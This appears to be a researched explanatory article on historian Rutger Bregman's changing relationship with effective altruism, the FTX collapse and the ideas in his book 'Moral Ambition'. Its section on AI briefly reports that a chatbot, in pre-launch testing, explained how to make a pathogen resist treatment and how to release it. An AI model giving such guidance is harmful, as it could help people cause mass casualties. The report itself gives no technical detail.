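# Rutger Bregman, "Moral Ambition" and effective altruism

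## What was Bregman's relationship with effective altruism before and after FTX collapsed?

Rutger Bregman (born 1988) is a Dutch historian who writes popular non-fiction. He became known for *Utopia for Realists*, in which he argues for a universal basic income and open borders, and *Humankind*, in which he argues that most people are decent. According to SXSW London's *Rutger Bregman*, these two books and *Moral Ambition* have together sold 2.5 million copies. In 2021 and 2022 he was a prominent advocate of effective altruism. By 2024 he was promoting his own idea, "moral ambition", and the School for Moral Ambition (the School), a non-profit he co-founded to move professionals into work on large problems.

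Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas and a movement focused on using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. Buying malaria nets for poor countries is a standard example. Some members practise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority.

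The most famous person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major EA donor. Before his fall, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* introduced him as a leading practitioner of EA who made money in order to give most of it away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried Share a Fundamental Flaw* (2022) pointed out that he was also close to the movement's thinkers, especially the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The scandal therefore affected the movement's ideas about how to make money as well as its funding.

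### The advocate, 2021–2022

In April 2021, Bregman took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. He later told an Amsterdam writer that the decision went back to an online calculator. While researching *Utopia for Realists*, at the time of Occupy Wall Street and its slogan about the 99%, he had entered his income and found that he was among the richest 1% of the world. He had learned at home that one should give away a substantial share, but he kept putting it off until the book royalties built up in his account. Dutch households gave about 0.4% of their income on average, which he thought was low. He considered a tenth of his gross income a serious figure and said he was not afraid to preach about it.

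Bregman made most of his donations through Effective Altruism Funds, which pools money and lets specialists choose the recipients. His donations had helped fund Vegans of Shanghai, a group he had never heard of and admitted he would never have thought to support. He also gave to GiveDirectly, which gives cash directly to very poor people. He called that a guilty pleasure, because malaria nets might do more good per euro.

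EA had changed Bregman's work as well as his giving. He said that plenty of people were already writing about cancel culture, but hardly anyone wrote about the risks of synthetic biology or the more than five million children under five who die each year of easily preventable diseases. He thought later historians might judge factory farming, extreme poverty and the neglect of dangers that could end humanity as we judge slavery, and he knew of no movement that took all of these as seriously as EA did. At this stage, he clearly sympathized with EA's longtermist concerns as well as its work on problems like malaria.

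In the same conversation, Bregman said he was thinking of writing a progressive self-help book that would make its readers' lives harder but bring them into line with their ideals. He makes nearly the same promise in the prologue to *Moralische Ambition*, the German edition of the book he eventually wrote. So he planned the book before the FTX scandal, and first mentioned it while explaining why he followed EA principles when donating.

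By the spring of 2022, Bregman was helping the Dutch effective altruism movement recruit. An interview with him was the main attraction at Effective Altruism NL's introductory evening in Utrecht on 28 April, according to Humanities Honours Blog's *Rutger Bregman x Effective Altruism* (2022), with humanity's long-term future among the subjects. EA Netherlands, the national organisation, counted thirteen university groups, up from one, and its newsletter had grown from 670 subscribers to around 1,500. It had also hired two full-time organisers in 2022, so it is unclear how much of this growth was due to Bregman.

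His fullest defence of EA from this period comes from an interview with Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that directs donations to effective causes. Giving What We Can published extracts on 14 September 2022 as *Rutger Bregman on Effective Giving*. "Effective altruism is a question. It's not an answer," Bregman said. The question was whether he was making the best use of his time, resources and money. He disagreed with some people's idea that effective altruists already know which causes are best and are dogmatic about it, and he thought intellectual humility was "quite present in the movement".

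He also answered a complaint from his own side of politics that talk of individual giving distracts from changing the system. He replied that both were necessary and cited the eighteenth-century abolitionist Anthony Benezet, who knew that he would persuade more people if he lived by what he preached. Bregman had made his pledge public for the same reason. He argued that giving is contagious and that a best-selling author could well give more than 10%. He presented donating as both a moral obligation and a thrill, saying that people who spend their days on reports that nobody reads discover that they can save lives.

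When Effektiv Spenden asked donors about their gifts, they mentioned Bregman more often than anyone else, including MacAskill and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about the duty to give helped to inspire EA. The charity thought this was because he was particularly good at reaching people outside the existing EA community. The finding covers only one charity's donors and doesn't show how much they gave, but it suggests that in the German-speaking world his audience was larger than that of the movement's founders, or at least more willing to credit him.

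### "Morele ambitie" and William MacAskill

On 26 September 2022, about six weeks before FTX collapsed, Bregman (2022) published *Nee, je bent niet goed zoals je bent* ("No, you are not fine the way you are") on De Correspondent, a member-funded Dutch journalism platform. The essay set out the idea that became his book. It defines "morele ambitie" ("moral ambition") as the will to make the world a much better place and to devote one's career to the great challenges of the time, such as climate change, child mortality, tax avoidance or the next pandemic.

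Bregman's argument starts from wasted talent. He sorts careers by ambition and idealism. Some people have neither, and write reports that no one reads. Consultants and bankers have ambition but not much idealism. Many young progressives have idealism but seem to disapprove of ambition, and care more about awareness than results. Bregman wants people to combine a careerist's drive with a good dose of idealism, and he offers three living people as models.

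One is Leah Garcés, an animal-rights campaigner who found allies among livestock farmers and persuaded more than fifty large American companies to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Another is Lucia Coulter, a doctor who left a London hospital to found the Lead Exposure Elimination Project and got Malawi's government to regulate lead in paint more strictly. A third is MacAskill. Bregman writes that MacAskill grew annoyed as a student with philosophers who talked endlessly and did nothing, co-founded Giving What We Can at 22, and gives away more than half of his income. He calls him a pioneer of EA, which by then had over two hundred chapters in seventy countries. By an estimate Bregman calls conservative, the movement's donations had already saved at least 100,000 lives.

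This praise for MacAskill and the movement is warm but selective. Everything Bregman admires in MacAskill has to do with giving and saving lives now, and he mentions neither longtermism nor earning to give. Earning to give would have fit awkwardly with his view that the flow of graduates into finance and consultancy is a colossal waste of talent, since people who earn to give may take exactly such jobs and justify them by their donations. Bregman does not draw this contrast himself, but his idea of a good career already differed from Bankman-Fried's before FTX collapsed. However, he recommends a test for choosing a problem that any effective altruist would recognise: how big it is, whether effective solutions exist, and how neglected it is.

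De Correspondent has since published a newer version of the essay, but it is unclear whether MacAskill is still in it. He does not appear in chapter 1 of the book, although Bregman reused the essay's title and much of its text there, including the start-up that sells subscriptions for electric toothbrush heads. Bregman replaced the essay's three models with Thomas Clarkson, a British abolitionist he introduces as his personal hero.

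MacAskill's absence from the chapter may partly be a verdict on him after FTX, but the evidence is thin. Garcés and Coulter are missing too, and Clarkson was already in the essay, where Bregman describes him riding 35,000 miles for the cause and then breaking down. A historian expanding an essay into a book has an obvious reason to open with a long historical story, and Bregman promises in the chapter to introduce "Thomas Clarksons" of our own time later.

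Bregman was still talking about EA in public a week after the essay. The show notes for *Rutger Bregman on Why People Are Decent* (2022), a 4 October episode of the podcast The Most Interesting People I Know, list his journey to EA, his ideas for solving its "billionaire problem" and his plans for an "EA-adjacent book". The wording is the host's, but it shows that Bregman saw a problem with the movement's rich donors before the richest of them brought it into disrepute, and that the coming book was perhaps never meant to be about EA as such. His views on billionaires were already well known, as he had become famous at Davos, the annual gathering of the very wealthy, by scolding the audience for not talking about taxes. When he explained his pledge, one reader had already remarked on the tension between his politics and EA's dependence on billionaire philanthropy.

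### After the collapse

On 9 December 2022, about a month after FTX went bankrupt, Bregman called the scandal "pretty heartbreaking" on American public radio (transcript in KUNM's *Can billionaires save the world*). He said he knew quite a few people in the community, and that so many of them were "very morally ambitious": they gave away a huge part of their income, almost all were vegan, and many had donated a kidney to a stranger. Now, he said, it turned out that they had been receiving money from a "completely fraudulent person", and many of the great causes they worked on were perhaps tainted as well.

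Less than three months after the essay, he used his own new term of praise for effective altruists. But he referred to the movement as "they". That may be a first sign of distance, or it may only reflect his role in the programme, since the host had invited him as a historian to explain EA to people who had barely heard of it.

The host, A Martínez, asked whether the world would need EA if billionaires paid fairer taxes. Bregman answered that billionaires should not exist and that most of their philanthropy was "just a scam" to distract people from corrupt business models and tax avoidance. But he added that governments were spending far too little on pandemic prevention, malaria nets and the risks of artificial intelligence, so he was glad that someone like Bill Gates was paying for such work. Even people on the far left, he said, had to acknowledge that such foundations had saved millions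 of lives. He thought the rich should pay their taxes first and then give away what they liked.

Bregman said he did not know whether the movement could recover its credibility. He thought the blow had been very big, but he expected EA to survive in some form because thousands of people and many institutions had grown up around it. He still thought that privileged young people who want to make a big difference deserved cheering on. He did not renounce EA in these remarks, but unlike in September, he did not invite anyone to join.

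The clearest account of what came next is a comment by James Herbert of EA Netherlands under Gruban (2025), *Thoughts on Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*, a post on EA's online forum. Herbert recalls 2022 as a year of hype, particularly in the Netherlands, where Bregman, one of the country's most prominent public intellectuals, was writing well-read articles on EA, discussing it on his podcast and speaking at EA events. In mid-2022 EA Netherlands thought Bregman might launch something that would sharply increase interest in EA, but by the end of the year it no longer thought so. Herbert writes that by mid-2023 Bregman had withdrawn his "wholehearted endorsement" of the movement and had started work on the School.

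Herbert was well placed to notice the change, since his organisation was making plans around what Bregman might do. But he was writing more than a year later and quotes no statement by Bregman from 2023, so both the date of the withdrawal and its cause, which he says was the FTX scandal, rest on his word. He describes the endorsement Bregman withdrew as wholehearted, so Bregman may have kept a partial one.

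The Dutch book, *Morele ambitie*, came out on 19 March 2024, according to the reader database The StoryGraph. The School started the same year. The German edition followed in December 2024 and the English one in May 2025. The Dutch edition appeared sixteen months after FTX collapsed, long enough for Bregman to have reworked a plan he had been discussing since before the scandal.

Later in 2024, the writer who interviewed Bregman for Big Think gave a different version of the story, stating that Bregman had seen EA's demise coming long before Bankman-Fried's downfall. The interviewer was not quoting Bregman, and the claim fits badly with what Bregman was saying at the time. In September 2022 he was telling readers to admire MacAskill and telling donors that EA was a humble, questioning movement. That December, with FTX already bankrupt, he would not predict whether EA could recover.

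Big Think quotes Bregman as saying that the movement "always felt like moral blackmailing to me". That is hard to reconcile with his position in 2022, when he called giving a tenth of one's income a moral obligation. He may have enjoyed giving but disliked the guilt all along, which is consistent with the excitement he described in the Effektiv Spenden interview. If so, he kept the dislike out of his public advocacy. Effective altruists noticed the mismatch in the forum discussion *Effective altruism is stumbling*, where one commenter pointed out that Bregman had been donating 10% for a while and that many people had taken the pledge because of him. Another suspected that the harsher phrases came from the interviewer.

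Bregman's ties to the movement's Dutch giving groups weakened but did not end. According to a comment under Gruban's post, he had once been heavily involved in the Tien Procent Club, which promotes giving away a tenth of one's income, but no longer was. Doneer Effectief, a Dutch platform for donations to effective charities, still listed him as an ambassador.

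## What does Bregman object to in effective altruism, and how do its defenders reply?

Bregman criticises EA but still admires much of it. In *On Moral Ambition with Rutger Bregman*, a 2025 episode of Ashtari and McElhone's podcast, he said he had most appreciated the "moral seriousness" of the movement's members. He said that people at his left-wing friends' conferences talked about fighting capitalism and then lived fairly normal lives, while effective altruists had changed how they spent their time. He also thought that journalists often gave a shallow picture of EA, and that its best critics were often effective altruists themselves.

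According to Shortform's *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman* (2025), a summary by a company that condenses non-fiction, Bregman ranks EA above traditional activism in the book but faults it for motivating people through guilt, for utilitarian reasoning that can justify bad means, and for being too weird for ordinary people. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The summary doesn't list longtermism among his criticisms, and his views on it are found mostly in his comments on AI.

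### Guilt

The complaint about guilt goes back to an argument that Singer published in 1972. Imagine that you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Wading in will ruin your clothes, but almost everyone agrees that you ought to do it. Singer thinks that whoever accepts this has accepted a general principle, and he builds the following argument on it:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
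2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything comparably important, we ought to do so.
3. By giving to aid organisations, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death at no comparable cost.
4. So they ought to give.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Neri, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, quotes Singer's strict wording, which exempts us only from sacrificing something "of comparable moral importance". Taken literally, this requires people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them about as much as it helped the recipient. Singer also offers a weaker version, which lets people keep anything of real moral significance but still rules out most luxuries. He denies that distance or the number of other people who could help makes a difference, so a child in the pond has the same claim on you even if ten bystanders are doing nothing.

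According to Shortform's summary, Bregman objects that effective altruism turns every decision into a moral test, so that buying a coffee becomes a choice to let a child die. Doing good then feels like a constant burden, and people burn out or give up. This fits his remark to Big Think about "moral blackmailing".

This is mainly a claim about psychology, since someone could accept all four steps and still think the argument a poor way to recruit people. Philosophers who reject the strict principle usually argue instead that the pond is a one-off emergency while global poverty is ongoing, so agreeing to ruin one suit does not commit anyone to a lifetime of rescues. Bregman's remark about blackmail suggests a similar objection, because a blackmailer demands more than he is entitled to, but Bregman was describing how the argument felt.

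Some effective altruists reply that Bregman is wrong to focus on guilt. One wrote on the movement's forum that a person who had just pulled a child out of a pond would be ecstatic, and that donors should feel the same. Bregman himself had called donating a thrill in 2022. The leader of a local EA group in Sweden added in 2025 that few organisers put much emphasis on guilt or obligation, because nearly everyone already wants to improve the world. He conceded that some readings in EA's introductory course do push the idea.

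Effective altruists discussing the Big Think article raised another reply. If enthusiasm recruits more people than guilt and keeps them longer, EA's own principles favour enthusiasm, and Bregman has suggested a better way to do EA. Critics call this move "EA judo", a term from the physicist Michael Nielsen. It defends the idea of EA well, and it fits Bregman's 2022 statement that EA is a question rather than an answer. But it is a weaker defence of the movement, because a group can agree in principle to use whatever motivates people and still assign the same readings.

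Bregman does not want to give up guilt entirely. He told Ashtari and McElhone that the right mix was 20% shame or guilt and 80% enthusiasm, and that there was a reason why humans are almost the only animals that can blush. His book opens by telling readers that they are not fine the way they are. He had been through a small midlife crisis in his early thirties and wanted tough medicine, so he wrote the book he needed. He admitted it might be the wrong book for somebody who was depressed and already felt guilty about the state of the world.

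So he and Singer differ in how much they criticise people and in what they criticise them for. Singer criticises how people spend their money, while Bregman criticises how they spend their working lives, which many readers take more personally. Effective altruists have noticed this, and one commenter found the School more savage than EA about the choices of people outside the movement, though gentler with its own members.

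A friendlier disagreement appears in Giving What We Can's *10 of the best quotes from Rutger Bregman’s Moral Ambition* (2025). Its author enjoyed the book's harshness but thought Bregman had misdiagnosed the problem. Most people already want to help, she or he argues, but the world's problems overwhelm them, so they lack "moral empowerment" rather than ambition. On this view people need a clear and achievable step more than a kick. Giving What We Can happens to offer one, the 10% Pledge, so it has an interest in the diagnosis. But Bregman's book contains some support for it. He reports that psychologists found few traits that distinguished people who joined the resistance in the Second World War from bystanders. The circumstance that stood out was that somebody had asked them, and 96% of those who got such a request agreed. (Organisers presumably asked people they expected to say yes, so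 the figure probably exaggerates the power of asking.)

### Earning to give and Bankman-Fried

Bregman objects to earning to give for two distinct reasons. He claims that lucrative work corrupts the people who do it, and that utilitarian reasoning lets people excuse harmful or even criminal ways of making money.

Bregman told Ashtari and McElhone that going to Goldman Sachs in order to donate can corrupt a young person. They will spend years among colleagues with other values, he said, while the "golden handcuffs" tighten and cynicism becomes easier. After ten or twenty years on Wall Street, he asked, "Will you still be the same person?" He allowed that friends outside work might help, but he expected staying the same to be hard.

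That seems plausible, though Bregman offered no figures on how many people who set out to earn and give stop giving. Fellows at his own School have about ten years of work experience on average, and some left McKinsey or corporate law firms when they were close to becoming partners. If a decade in such places reliably destroyed people's ideals, the School would have trouble finding these fellows. They may be exceptions whose ideals survived, but people who publicly pledge to give away part of their income may be exceptions too.

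Bregman also objects to how effective altruism uses talent, even when corruption is not a concern. He said that the left cares about redistributing money, but that he may care even more about how society distributes talent. A banker who keeps every promise to donate still spends the working day on banking. Whether that is a waste depends on the problem, because some charities would benefit more from another million euros than from another employee, while others have money but cannot find the right person. Bregman thinks the shortage of talented people is more serious than the shortage of money.

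Defenders of EA mostly answer that he is describing an earlier version of the movement. "Are we really doing the earn-to-give thing again here?" one of them asked in the discussion of the Big Think article. As early as 2015, MacAskill wrote for 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises on careers, that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. Bregman himself told Ashtari and McElhone that the idea "was popular at a time". Bregman's objection is therefore fairly weak as a criticism of what EA recommends today, but it is stronger as a criticism of the movement's past, since Bankman-Fried chose his career when EA was promoting the strategy more eagerly.

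Bregman's claim about utilitarianism is more serious. According to Shortform, he thinks EA's approach can justify questionable means, and that people who earn to give may have to succeed in industries that do harm. His example in the book is Bankman-Fried. The worry is that if only the total amount of good matters, a fraud that pays for enough malaria nets could be the right thing to do.

There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried thought along these lines. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial that he did not believe utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that the only rule that mattered to him was to maximise utility. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account matches what he had said in public. Before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance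 of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would take it and was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

Effective altruists had warned against this way of thinking. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that maximising is perilous because it pushes everything else aside and you may be wrong about what to maximise. He believed EA avoided the worst consequences because most of its members were moderate in practice and cared about several things at once. So the movement had not ignored the problem. But his warning also supports part of Bregman's criticism, since Karnofsky thought the danger came from EA's central idea and that people's reluctance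 to follow it all the way protected against that danger.

Bregman's two claims also describe nearly opposite people. One is a corrupted banker who stops caring about malaria, and the other is a utilitarian who cares so much about doing good that he will steal for it. Bankman-Fried can hardly be a clear example of both. Neither description fits the ordinary effective altruist, who has a normal job and donates a tenth of their salary.

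The Big Think article blurred these distinctions further. It called EA a "misguided" movement that wanted to "weaponize" capitalism to protect the planet and the human race. Those are the journalist's words, and effective altruists objected to them more than to anything Bregman said. One could not see how giving about 10% of his income to global health and animal welfare charities fit that description. Another said turning capitalism against the world's worst problems sounded like a good idea. Some commenters also pointed out that EA had not died, although the article referred to its "demise".

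### Quakers and evangelicals

Bregman also thinks that EA's culture keeps it small. He told Ashtari and McElhone that the movement had become almost too rational, and that its spreadsheets gave the impression that everything could be calculated. But he accepts basic cost comparisons. Training a guide dog costs around $40,000, he said, and the same money could cure hundreds of people of trachoma, an infection that causes blindness in poor countries. He agreed that one should probably help the hundreds. In one chapter of his book, he tells readers to "learn to weep over spreadsheets".

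Bregman is bothered by who EA attracts, which seemed to him to be a particular group of "radical nerds". When McElhone asked what was wrong with nerds, he said he meant nothing negative by it, and the conversation moved to how many other people such a movement leaves out. Shortform gives a harsher version of the criticism, in which EA's abstract calculations, unusual causes and extreme lifestyles put people off, and members who live and work mainly with each other lose touch with how everyone else thinks.

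This seems to conflict with a line from the book that Giving What We Can quotes with approval, that people who want to make a difference "can't be afraid to come across as weird". Bregman adds that every milestone of civilisation began as the crazy idea of some subculture. The two positions are compatible if odd people have to start a movement and more conventional people have to join before it can win. He finds that pattern in his favourite historical example.

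Bregman told Ashtari and McElhone that effective altruists were "a little bit like" the Quakers, a small Protestant sect that believed in radical equality and drove the early campaign against the British slave trade. The Quakers petitioned Parliament in 1783, and nine of the twelve founders of the main abolitionist society in 1787 were Quakers. In Bregman's account, they could not get much done by themselves because most people found them very weird. The movement took off after evangelical Christians joined, who were more charismatic and closer to the mainstream. In 2022 and 2023, when he and others began thinking about the School, Bregman concluded that EA needed its own evangelicals, people who would take up some of its powerful ideas but might be motivated by excitement or company as much as by altruism.

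The analogy is rather flattering to EA, since effective altruists correspond to the Quakers, who were right first. It also suggests complementing the movement rather than replacing it, because the evangelicals did not supplant the Quakers, who kept supplying committee members, money and a national network. Shortform finds a stronger position in the book, that moral ambition is an alternative to both activism and EA.

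The historical comparison is imperfect. Quakers refused to swear oaths, which kept them out of Parliament, so however normal they seemed, they needed allies like the evangelical MP William Wilberforce. Quakers and evangelicals also shared a single aim, ending the slave trade, whereas people who share EA's methods may disagree about what to work on.

Bregman's own stories also complicate the division between nerds and normal people. One of his heroes is James Stephen, an evangelical lawyer obsessed with the details of maritime law, whom he calls a "radical nerd". In 1806 Stephen suggested banning the foreign slave trade, ostensibly as a wartime measure against France. Only 30 to 40 members of Parliament were present, and the bill passed easily. Most of them did not realise that British slavers were sailing under foreign flags to avoid regulation, and that the ban would therefore affect them.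 By Bregman's account, the law stopped around three quarters of the British trade.

Many effective altruists accept the criticism of their culture. In the forum discussions, some said that the movement was academic and hard to relate to, and that millions of people would give effectively only if they could choose between several versions of it. Others replied that growth was never the aim. If the best options do a hundred times more good than typical ones, moving one person into an outstanding career achieves as much as recruiting a hundred ordinary helpers. Bregman accepts the premise, saying that the best charities may be 100 or even 1,000 times better than the average. He needs to show that a larger and warmer movement would still send people to the best options. His critics have to explain how a small movement would win the political fights that some of those options require.

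### Longtermism and AI

The harshest phrase about longtermism that people connect with Bregman comes from Marijn Scheltens, the School's community manager, who contrasted the School's "radical kindness" with EA's "hyper-rationalist, longtermist vibe". Bregman himself has been friendlier, as his remarks on threats to humanity in 2021 and 2022 showed. One reader on the forum reports that the book lists catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a promising field for morally ambitious people, which suggests that Bregman doesn't regard the subject as a distraction. However, Shortform includes work on AI risk among the unusual causes that make EA off-putting.

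He spoke about the danger more urgently in the 2025 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series by prominent thinkers. At Stanford on 11 November, he said that a revolutionary technology was "threatening our very existence", according to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*. He compared the moment to 1948, when Bertrand Russell gave the first Reith Lectures under the threat of the atomic bomb.

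In *Tempering the power of the machine*, a published extract from the lectures, Bregman wrote that companies were racing to create "alien minds" that we might not be able to control, but he spent far more space on more familiar harms: loneliness, addictive apps and AI companions. His model for a response was the temperance movement, which fought the alcohol industry in the nineteenth century and eventually won a constitutional ban in the United States. He warned Silicon Valley that public anger could become just as fierce. Many critics of technology companies who have no interest in longtermism could have agreed with nearly all of this.

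By June 2026 Bregman was arguing with those critics. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he accused the left of treating AI as the right had treated climate change, moving from one form of denial to the next as the evidence came in. He wrote that David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, had tested a chatbot before its launch, and it had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. He also cited the Japanese doomsday cult that killed twelve people with sarin gas in 1995 and had also sought Ebola. Today, he wrote, such a group could order DNA sequences online and a chatbot would guide them.

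Bregman, though, saw concentrated power as the deepest risk. He argued that rulers granted people rights because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. States that live on oil need their citizens less and often treat them worse. If machines do most of the work, their owners may not need the rest of us at all. The researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this prospect the "intelligence curse". Bregman rejected a moratorium on AI development because he expected the work to move to Texas, Abu Dhabi or an autocracy. He wanted more AI expertise inside governments, international treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and large European investments in computing power.

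Bregman (2026) went further in *Yes, you should panic about AI* on 11 November, a year to the day after the Stanford lecture. He admitted that he had believed the sceptics for years, and that he had thought "what a waste of talent" when he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI. He now believed that the people he had considered crazy had been right about AI's capabilities for a decade. He singled out Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be doing tasks on their own by 2026, and who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. According to Bregman, the world was running five months ahead of that scenario's timeline.

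The confession is hard to reconcile with his public statement in December 2022 that AI was a neglected risk. He may have repeated a standard EA list without fully believing the item on AI, or he may have become more sceptical later, since the sceptical views he recalls are mostly from 2024 and 2025. He usually makes the "waste of talent" charge against consultants and bankers, and here he withdrew it from people who work on one of EA's best-known causes.

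Bregman's case for acting on AI rests on the dangers that people alive now could face within five or ten years, and on the forecasters' track record. It doesn't rely on the enormous number of people who may live in the future, so making it did not turn him into a longtermist. Many effective altruists who work on AI argue the same way, and they would add that EA is a method for choosing problems that people can use without being longtermists.

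## What did "Moral Ambition" take from effective altruism, and did it give credit?

*Moral Ambition* (Bregman, 2025) begins with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who meditated for some 60,000 hours and became known for having "the happiest brain on earth". Bregman is unimpressed because Ricard spent thirty years in a monastery and, in Bregman's view, did little for others. He prefers Thomas Clarkson, who wore himself out and helped to end the British slave trade.

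Bregman's main complaint is still wasted talent. His 2022 essay cited research in which about 8% of workers called their own job useless and another 17% doubted whether it added anything to society. He also reported that 45% of Harvard's graduates went into finance or consultancy. In the book he calls idealists who hold the right opinions but achieve little "Noble Losers", and tells them that winning is a moral duty. When Clarkson's pleas on behalf of enslaved people failed, he publicised the fate of the slave ships' crews, a fifth of whom died on each voyage, and politicians began to listen. Bregman is content with this tactic, but Regina Munch, who reviewed the book for Commonweal, distrusts people who are comfortable managing public opinion in this way.

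Effective altruists also care more about results than intentions, but Bregman could have written this part of the book without them. He draws its lessons from abolitionists, the Dutch resistance, Rosa Parks and the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He took much more from EA in his advice on choosing what to work on and in the two chapters about charities.

### Three tools for choosing a career

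Bregman wrote in the essay that a full-time career lasts 80,000 hours, or 10,000 working days, or 2,000 working weeks, and that how we spend this time is one of the most important moral decisions of our lives. 80,000 Hours takes its name from the same calculation: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025) pointed out that the organisation's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, had already made a similar plea in a 2016 book also called *80,000 Hours*. The School for Moral Ambition's page for *Moral Ambition* counts only in weeks, although a promotional text for the book in UK Fundraising used the 80,000 hours. The main change is in tone, as Bregman starts by telling readers off, while Todd offers them a career that is both fulfilling and good for the world.

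Bregman takes his second tool from baseball. The statistician Keith Woolner thought scouts misjudged players by looking at totals such as home runs. He instead measured how much more a player produced than his replacement would have, and called the difference "value over replacement player" (VORP). The School for Moral Ambition's *Want to Know the Real Impact of Your Work?* (2024) applies this idea to a surgeon. She saves a patient's life, but in a rich country another surgeon would probably have done the operation, and many aspiring surgeons never got a training place.

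Effective altruists call this counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. VORP covers only part of it because it leaves out indirect effects. For example, if you take a job, the person you beat to it will do something else, which may also be valuable. A new charity may attract donations that would otherwise have gone to a better one. But Bregman's version is easier to remember, and Gruban welcomed it as a more accessible way to explain the idea.

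The closest match is between Bregman's three S's and EA's ITN framework. Bregman looks for problems that are sizeable, solvable and sorely overlooked. Effective altruists ask about a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses the even closer terms "big in scale", "neglected" and "solvable".

The ITN framework has a mathematical form that the three S's lack. Effective altruists want to know how much good an extra euro or hour of work would do, and they split the answer into three factors:

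good done per extra euro = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra euro)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the product of the factors equals the quantity on the left. The last factor measures neglectedness. An extra million euros increases a budget of ten million by 10%, but a budget of ten billion by only 0.01%. Because the factors are multiplied, a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on another.

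Bregman turns this formula into a checklist. The School for Moral Ambition's *What World Problem Do You Want to Tackle?* (2024) tells readers to look for problems with all three properties, but does not explain how to choose between two that qualify. It treats solvability mostly as a question of whether there is convincing evidence for your particular approach, which is useful advice for someone about to start a project. The article mentions a company that gave away a pair of shoes for every pair it sold. Researchers found that the free shoes made no difference to the recipients' lives.

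The checklist inherits a weakness that effective altruists have discussed for years: the result depends on how broadly you define the problem. Malaria looks more promising than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. In the School's own example, climate change is about as sizeable as a problem can be, but it isn't sorely overlooked, because governments already spend billions on clean electricity. Sustainable farming often is overlooked, according to the School. A reader can therefore rule out climate change or choose it, depending on how broadly they define it.

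### Lucia Coulter's career

Bregman's best example of these tools is Coulter, the doctor who founded the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP). In the essay, he estimated that she would have saved about twenty lives over a career in medicine and would save thousands as LEEP's founder.

Lead poisoning scores well on all three S's. About one in three children worldwide has a dangerous level of lead in their blood, and by the School's figures lead kills a million people a year. It is solvable because governments can restrict lead in paint, and only 48% of countries had such laws. It is also badly overlooked, since charities spent $6 million to $10 million on it worldwide in 2021, or about $6 to $10 for each death. An extra million dollars would have increased that spending by 10% to 17%.

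LEEP calculates that the stricter rules it won in Malawi would add 43,000 healthy years of life and improve the health of 215,000 children. If saving a child's life adds around 60 healthy years, that is equivalent to saving about 700 children. So Bregman's "thousands" is right only if LEEP repeats its success in other countries, paint manufacturers obey the new rules, and Malawi would not soon have adopted them without LEEP.

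Bregman also compares one doctor's work with what a whole organisation achieved through its staff and donors. He picked Coulter after she had succeeded, but a doctor deciding whether to resign has to consider the charities that fail.

The School writes that LEEP's success "would have never happened without Lucia". VORP gives a reason to doubt this. LEEP came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, which finds promising ideas for charities and then recruits people to carry them out. If Lucia Coulter had stayed at her hospital job, someone else might have founded a charity to fight lead paint.

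The comparison still favors Coulter under some harsh assumptions, though. If "thousands" means 2,000 lives and a new founder has a one in ten chance of saving that many, the expected number is 200. If the next-best founder would have achieved 80% as much, Coulter's own contribution falls to 40 lives, which is still twice Bregman's figure for a medical career. (If that figure doesn't already allow for the doctor who would replace her, it should be lower too.) So Bregman is probably right that she did more good by leaving medicine, but her advantage could be much smaller than a hundredfold.

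This argument about doctors is familiar in EA too. Todd told an interviewer in the Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* that doctors have less impact than people think.

### Rob Mather and Charity Entrepreneurship

Chapter 5 is about Rob Mather, a London strategy consultant who in 2003 came across a television documentary about Terri, a girl who had suffered terrible burns at age two. He planned a sponsored swim with two friends to raise money for her. They called other people, who called others, and eventually 10,000 people in 73 countries took part.

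Mather then asked what else he could do with this talent for organising. He listed problems in poor countries, where a little money can do a lot, and chose malaria, which was killing three thousand children a day, or what he called "seven jumbo jets full". Long-lasting insecticide-treated nets worked, but the world was distributing only about 5 million a year. He founded the Against Malaria Foundation in 2004. By 2026, it had raised $833 million and funded 370 million nets, according to its *AMF in the Media*.

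Bregman uses this story to show that compassion does more good when people work out where it is needed most, which is a very EA message. Mather's charity is several years older than the EA movement, but effective altruists found it, recommended it and gave it a lot of money. In 2018 it was the most common choice among donors who answered the movement's survey, according to the introduction to Mather's EA conference talk, *Against Malaria Foundation*. Bregman credited the movement with this support in his 2022 essay, but the School's article on the three S's tells Mather's story without mentioning EA.

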